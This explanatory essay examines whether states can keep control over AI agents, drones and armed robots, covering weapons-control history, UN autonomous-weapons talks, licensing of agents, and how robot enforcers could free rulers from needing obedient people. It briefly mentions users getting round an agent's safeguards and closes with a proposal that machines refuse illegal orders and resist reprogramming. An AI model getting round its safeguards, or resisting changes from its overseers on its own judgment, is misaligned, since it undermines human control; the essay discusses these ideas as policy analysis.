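A state that relies on manufacturers' voluntary restrictions can lose that control when a company updates its software. DJI's software used to keep its drones out of restricted areas, such as airports, but in January 2025 the company replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It said that decisions about where to fly belonged to the operator.

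Even fewer rules cover armed ground robots. U.S. federal law restricts armed drones as aircraft, so those restrictions don't apply to robots that stay on the ground. In 2024 an Ohio company, Throwflame, began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for $9,420, and said it was legal in 48 states. In the European Union, ordinary drone pilots may not drop objects or carry dangerous goods, and national gun laws would cover a robot with a rifle. China bans nearly all private guns, including those mounted on robots. Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, but the promise doesn't bind buyers, who can mount weapons themselves with ordinary tools.

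### Uranium, guns and encryption

This kind of control has worked best with nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows no armed group has ever had one. The physics has been public for decades, but a bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimate. Producing either takes reactors or halls full of centrifuges, which inspectors can find. Even after the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, Pakistan needed years of work and a worldwide buying network to use them. Training a large AI model resembles enrichment in that both need rare equipment in a conspicuous building. But a trained model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied for the price of a hard drive.

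Firearms are a better guide to drones and robots. Japan has very strict gun laws and usually only a handful of gun deaths a year, but in July 2022 a man killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had made at home. Home-made guns can be poor weapons. The man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 killed two people nearby, but his guns jammed repeatedly. Better designs and kits have since spread. American police sent 1,629 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that requires serial numbers and background checks for many kits. Drone parts are harder to restrict than gun parts because they have many more lawful uses. Still, the Japanese case suggests that controls may keep a weapon rare for a long time even if a skilled person can evade them.

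States largely failed to control who got encryption software. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave anyone strong encryption for email. American law treated such software as a munition, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, which people abroad could scan to run the program. The government relaxed most of its controls in 2000. Published AI models spread in the same way, but developing a new leading model takes thousands of chips, whereas one programmer could write PGP. States therefore have a way to control future AI models that they never had with encryption. Police also found other ways to investigate criminals who used encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch officers broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, and read millions of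 messages. Police could do something similar to a gang that uses AI, provided they know which gang to look for.

### The Geneva talks

A 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Autonomous weapons have no equivalent rule, and the main UN talks on them have been about how armies should behave.

U.N. talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Seven countries proposed negotiating binding rules, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A group of governmental experts will draft it and recommend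 whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Because the talks require consensus, one such objection is enough to block binding rules.

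The experts had already spent three years drafting a text. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would ban any use of autonomous weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians or otherwise comply with the laws of war. It says those laws bind "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals", including rebel armies in civil wars. It also requires states to suppress violations by people on their territory.

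The draft covers some non-state groups, but only for what they do during an armed conflict. The laws of war don't apply to someone who sends a drone after a business rival in peacetime, so ordinary criminal law has to deal with him. A ban on killing civilians is also unlikely to deter groups that want to kill them. *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018), published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, noted that indiscriminate violence may be what a terrorist group wants.

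Rules on supply would matter more for the monopoly, but they became weaker. Under the December draft, states were not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that couldn't be used lawfully. At the experts' last session, in September 2026, the chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing "and other issues". *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026) records his explanation that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. Armenia regretted that the revised text didn't address the transfer of such weapons or their diversion to other users.

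Diplomats have known about this gap for years. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms, the experts' guiding principles of 2018 already asked states to consider safeguards against terrorists acquiring the weapons. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, adopted in December 2025, expresses concern about the weapons spreading to "unauthorized recipients and non‑State actors", but only in its preamble, and it does not ask states to do anything specific about the problem.

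Even a strong rule on transfers might miss the weapons that armed groups use. The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said in September that a system's capabilities count, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, the draft would cover a camera drone once somebody had added a grenade and a targeting program, but it might not cover the three parts while different people were selling them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the experts' final report gives no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

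### Licensing AI agents

Noah Smith compares AI agents with guns and tanks, which suggests licensing them, though he doesn't explain how that would work. A government could license developers, the companies that host models, or every user. A user's licence might require proof of identity and a background check, as a gun licence does in many countries. The host could keep records and report suspicious requests.

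Smith suspects that governments haven't done this because nobody has yet used an agent for an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. In Noahpinion he observes that governments regulated drones early, probably because people found them annoying and intrusive, not because they feared assassination. If he is right, governments may write the rules for AI agents in the weeks after a disaster. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened government surveillance, 45 days after the 2001 attacks, and a frightened legislature is unlikely to write a narrow law.

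Licensing every user would take a lot of time and money. If 100 million people applied and each spent two hours and $50, the total would be 200 million hours and $5 billion. If the licensing check wrongly refused 1% of them, a million people would have to compete for work without a tool that the people around them used.

A narrower licence would be much less of a burden. Most people never need an agent that can design a virus or break into a power station, so hosts could offer ordinary agents to anyone and check only customers who want those abilities. Anthropic did something like this by limiting Mythos to chosen partners. But a general agent may still have dangerous abilities behind its safeguards, and Smith's angry teenager starts by getting round those safeguards.

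Models on home computers are harder to control, because people who download an open-weight model don't have to pass a host's check. A licence requirement would therefore bind only those willing to obey it. To enforce it on everyone else, a government would have to search private computers or require every chip to report what it was running.

Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to use the best models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2025 that trying to stop AI from spreading would leave everyone dependent on a few providers, so that a single failure could do great damage. They think it is safer to strengthen the defences. Officials can also abuse these controls more directly, by refusing to let an opposition party or a newspaper use an agent, or by reading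 every chip's activity to learn what such groups are working on.

Licensing doesn't have to give the state too much power. Many democracies license guns, and applicants refused by the police can appeal to a court. The danger depends mostly on how far down the supply chain the state goes. Inspecting the data centres that could train a leading model would take a small agency with narrow powers, because there are few such buildings and large companies own them. Inspecting every laptop would require something close to Bostrom's universal monitoring, and whoever ran it would gain far more power than the licence took away from criminals.

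## Whether rulers still need people to obey them

An agency that inspected every laptop would need inspectors, who could refuse to do the work. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that every ruler depends on enforcers who could refuse to obey. A sultan might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", Hume wrote, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

Rulers have needed soldiers and police who will fire when ordered, officials who keep records and collect taxes, and workers who produce something to tax. If machines did all this work, a ruler could lose most of his legitimacy and still govern.

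### When soldiers refuse

In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos, the ruler of the Philippines, claimed victory in an election that many observers thought he had rigged. His defence minister and a senior general turned against him and shut themselves in two military camps in Manila. Hundreds of thousands of people filled the highway outside, and marines in armoured vehicles stopped rather than drive over them. On 24 February Colonel Braulio Balbas had howitzers and mortars within range of the rebels. His general repeatedly ordered him to fire, but Balbas stalled, saying he was still positioning his guns. The same morning, several military helicopter crews landed in the rebels' camp and joined them. Marcos fled the next day.

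*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, defections multiplied the ratio of successes to failures by more than four. For example, one success for every three failures would become about three successes for every two failures.

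Some defections may be a result of a campaign's success rather than a cause of it, since soldiers are more likely to abandon a ruler who is already losing. The data also leave out campaigns that governments crushed before anybody recorded them. Defections occurred in only 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth note that in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, civilians and officials may have changed sides when the security forces didn't. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore remove one important way of bringing down a government, but there are others.

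Researchers disagree about whether peaceful protest makes soldiers more likely to refuse orders. Stephan and Chenoweth expected that it would but found no significant effect. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, report that nonviolent tactics are much more likely than violent ones to cause defections. They count soldiers who merely stand by, as Balbas did, as defectors. *Disaggregating Defection* attributes the mixed results partly to earlier studies lumping different kinds of disloyalty together. It finds that nonviolent campaigns make large-scale shifts of loyalty more likely, but only certain kinds.

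Soldiers who abandon a ruler don't necessarily side with the public. In Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), Chenoweth questions the usual story that crowds in Egypt forced one part of the regime to turn against the other. The Egyptian army pushed out President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, then removed his elected successor in 2013 and took power itself.

Rulers can also guard against refusals without machines. One way is to divide the security forces into specialised bodies. In research summarised by the Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in an average country was 76% with minimally divided forces and 14% with moderately divided ones. Another way is to find other people who will obey. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A court sent him to prison, other officers led the troops in, and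 the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Bahrain has long recruited police from Pakistan and other countries, who have fewer ties to the people they face.

A ruler's closest supporters are usually a greater danger to him than crowds. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. Robot soldiers might protect a dictator from a mutiny in the ranks, but he would still have to trust the ministers and engineers who could give the robots orders.

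### Facial recognition and protest in China

Surveillance can reduce the number of police a ruler needs long before robots replace them. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (*AI-tocracy*, 2023) studied whether local governments in China buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology reduces unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts and found some 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

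They compared each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with itself over time, and allowed for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. By their averages, about 18 more incidents led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, in prefectures that signed 1.7 a quarter on average.

Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate the effect of unrest. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a city can affect whether people protest there too, and it is unlikely to affect the police budget in any other way. When they looked only at the variation in unrest that the weather explained, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

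It is harder to tell whether the cameras work, because the places with the most unrest buy the most. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that usually goes with more unrest, and found that it had less effect in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern cities. Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits did desk work.

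This evidence is unusually good for a subject on which governments publish so little. It still depends on news reports, so if the police kept journalists away from a protest, the data would not include it. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They don't claim that China's stability is mainly due to AI.

Later events suggest that the effect has limits. In November 2022 people in Shanghai, Beijing and other closely watched cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions. Police later used phone data to trace some of them, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks protest in China, counted about 1,400 acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, roughly 45% more than a year earlier. Most concerned unpaid wages, housing or land. Perhaps the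 cameras are better at stopping political organisers than workers who have nothing to lose, though the count doesn't test that.

Chinese surveillance also still relies on many people. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimated that about 1% of the population may act as informants, and he argued that this network matters more than the technology.

### Police machines and their operators

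Police already use robots and drones, but mostly to watch people. In many American cities, a drone reaches an emergency before the officers do and sends them video. Police in Shenzhen and other Chinese cities have gone on patrol with humanoid robots, which so far seem to be mainly for publicity. New York tried a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station for a few months starting in September 2023. It couldn't climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it.

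A few machines have carried weapons.

| Place | What the machine did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2016 | A bomb-disposal robot carried explosives to a gunman and killed him | Steered it and set off the charge |
| West Bank, 2022 | Fixed turrets fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters | Operated the turrets remotely |
| Haryana, India, 2024 | Drones dropped tear gas on farmers marching to Delhi | Flew the drones and blocked the road |
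| Lyptsi, Ukraine, 2024 | Ground robots and drones captured Russian positions | Piloted the machines from a distance |

The attack at Lyptsi came closest to replacing soldiers. Palladium reports that dozens of machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Jamming can still stop most such machines, and the Indian farmers flew kites to tangle the drones. There is no public evidence that any police force has let a machine decide whom to shoot.

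Someone operating a robot remotely can refuse an order, as a soldier can, but may be less likely to because he is in no danger and doesn't have to face the crowd. If one operator could control ten machines, a force of 1,000 machines would need only 100 operators, and a ruler could pick them for loyalty and record everything they did. So partial automation may weaken enforcers' power to check a ruler by refusing orders well before robots can act alone.

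### Holding a mine and governing a city

People who expect robots to free rulers from public opinion argue that if machines do the work, a ruler will need to guard only the mines, power stations and factories that produce more machines. Their opponents answer that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel the people who lived there. Insurgents choose where to strike, so they would attack whichever road or power line the robots guarded least.

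Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, is a good example for the opponents. It had fewer than 200,000 people in the late 1980s, and its copper mine supplied around two fifths of the country's exports. In late 1988 local landowners, angry about the pollution and their small share of the money, began blowing up the pylons that carried the mine's electricity. The mine closed in May 1989. The government sent in the army and blockaded the island, and thousands of people died, but the mine has never reopened. However, Papua New Guinea's army was small and poorly equipped, so the case is weak evidence about a strong state with plenty of machines.

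China has kept control of Xinjiang, which produces oil, gas and about a fifth of the world's cotton, although many of its Uyghur inhabitants resent Chinese rule. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found advertisements for more than 90,000 security jobs there in the year to July 2017. Around that time the government detained a million or more people, mostly Uyghurs. So a state can hold a region without popular consent, and without killing or expelling most of its people, if it is willing to imprison them on a huge scale. This took a very large number of guards and police, who came from or answered to a country of 1.4 billion people where the government had far more support than it had in Xinjiang. Machines that did the work of guards and police might let a ruler with less support do the same.

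The United States also had too few troops in Iraq. By a common rule of thumb, an occupier needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, which in 2003 meant about 500,000 for Iraq. The American-led forces never had half that many. No robot can do an occupying soldier's job, but if one could and cost $50,000, 500,000 of them would cost $25 billion, less than half of what the United States spent on the war in a typical year.

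A shortage of information would be harder to fix. Soldiers in Iraq often couldn't tell an insurgent from a shopkeeper unless somebody told them, and people who hated or feared the occupiers had good reason to keep quiet. Constant surveillance might supply some of the missing information.

Afghanistan offers evidence both that robots would make rulers less dependent on soldiers' obedience and that rulers would still need people to maintain the robots. When American forces left in 2021, the government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, but many surrendered or went home without fighting. Robots wouldn't have made deals with the Taliban. But the Afghan air force, the most mechanised part of the armed forces, depended on foreign contractors for repairs. American officials had warned that without them none of its aircraft would stay fit for combat for more than a few months. A robot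 army whose mechanics left would have had the same problem.

Whether a ruler needs people's obedience also depends on what the ruler wants to hold. An offshore gas platform is easier to guard than a pipeline that runs through many villages. In 2001 Colombian guerrillas bombed one oil pipeline about 170 times. A modern city is even harder to hold by force, because most of its wealth comes from people who turn up for work, repair things and trust each other enough to trade, and guards can do little to make them do these things well.

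Even a ruler who wants only the minerals may find it cheaper to share them. Militants in the Niger Delta severely cut Nigeria's oil output in the 2000s. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty and monthly payments, which eventually went to about 30,000 people, and production recovered. These people got a share because they could wreck the pipelines, whether or not they thought the government was legitimate. If robots made the pipelines safe, the government would no longer have that reason to pay.

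### Living without taxpayers

About half of all tax revenue in rich countries comes from social security contributions and taxes on wages and other personal income. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks what would happen if AI and robots made human labour unnecessary. He argues that European elites shared power and wealth in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. They supported schools and hospitals partly because they needed skilled, healthy workers. With AI and robots, elites would no longer need those workers and surveillance would make revolt less likely, so they would have little reason to keep paying for everyone else.

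Carvalho thinks this could be worse than feudalism. A medieval lord depended on his peasants for food and on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate, and custom gave him duties towards them. A rich family with enough robots could make its own food, clothes and buildings. He imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots. The family then no longer sells cars, hires staff or buys much, so the state has few transactions to tax. He presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome.

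His prediction about taxes depends on how much the state can collect from the owners. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30% and 40 is profit taxed at 20%. The state collects 26. If machines replace all the workers and output stays the same, the state collects only 20. But if output doubles, it collects 40 without needing any worker's cooperation. A government that could tax the machines, or owned them, might be richer than before.

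Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry more about this second possibility in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that governments funded by oil or minerals tend to neglect their people because they don't need them to be productive. Equatorial Guinea is a clear example. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but most of its people stayed poor, and its president has ruled since 1979. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people.

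The evidence for the resource curse is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil makes autocracies less likely to become democratic, especially since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect overall.

Norway is the best-known exception. When it found large amounts of oil in 1969, it had a competent civil service and had been a democracy for decades. Its parliament put most of the oil money into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each inhabitant. This suggests that people who already control their government can keep control of a windfall. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, and their police were still human, so Norway's experience doesn't show whether institutions would survive if people's work lost its value.

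Some autocrats with oil also spend heavily on their citizens. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending, including 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry. He didn't need taxes from his subjects, but he evidently wanted to keep his subjects quiet and his security forces loyal. An autocrat with robot police would have less reason to spend money on either group. So the comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because rulers with oil still need people to enforce their orders.

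Rulers don't always share power with the people they need. Foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work in Qatar, but they have very little political influence, because their right to stay depends on their jobs and the country can recruit others. Workers gain power over a ruler when they can stop work together and the ruler can't quickly replace them.

### The last people a ruler would need

Palladium expects machines to take over the fighting while people move to maintenance, refinement and training, much as the Chinese police moved towards desk work. The last jobs left to people would probably be awkward repairs, the hardest parts of chipmaking, and deciding what the machines should do. Most countries import their advanced chips, so their rulers would depend partly on people abroad whom they could not control.

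A small group of specialists can greatly harm a ruler by refusing to work. In the autumn of 1978 Iran's oil workers, a few tens of thousands of people in a country of about 36 million, went on strike against the Shah. Within weeks, oil production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. The Shah had relied largely on oil money rather than taxes. He left the country in January 1979.

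But specialists can also lose. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike illegally. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and those who hadn't joined the strike kept many flights running.

The difference depends largely on how many spare specialists there are. Suppose a robot army relies on ten engineers, and each would obey an unlawful order with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. If the army needs all ten, the chance that it keeps working is

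$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. If any three of the ten can keep it running, the chance is 99.8%. So a ruler who needs fewer people isn't safer if each of them is essential, and he has a strong reason to train replacements. In practice the engineers would watch each other, so one refusal might encourage the rest, or one arrest might frighten them.

Engineers are also weaker than soldiers in some ways. They have no weapons of their own, and a ruler can pay ten people extremely well and watch them constantly. Refusing to repair the robots takes time to have an effect. Balbas could stop the shelling by not firing, but working robots might still clear a square on the day every mechanic resigned. An engineer who can switch the robots off or change their instructions can refuse with much more immediate effect.

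Machines might themselves refuse some orders if their makers trained them to reject illegal ones. Shulman adds in an interview with 80,000 Hours that they would also have to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, because otherwise a ruler could remove the refusal. He wants several political factions to approve and audit the machines' principles jointly, so that no one group could change them. The people whose approval was required could still refuse even when human mechanics were no longer needed, as long as the ruler couldn't replace those people or alter the machines without their approval.
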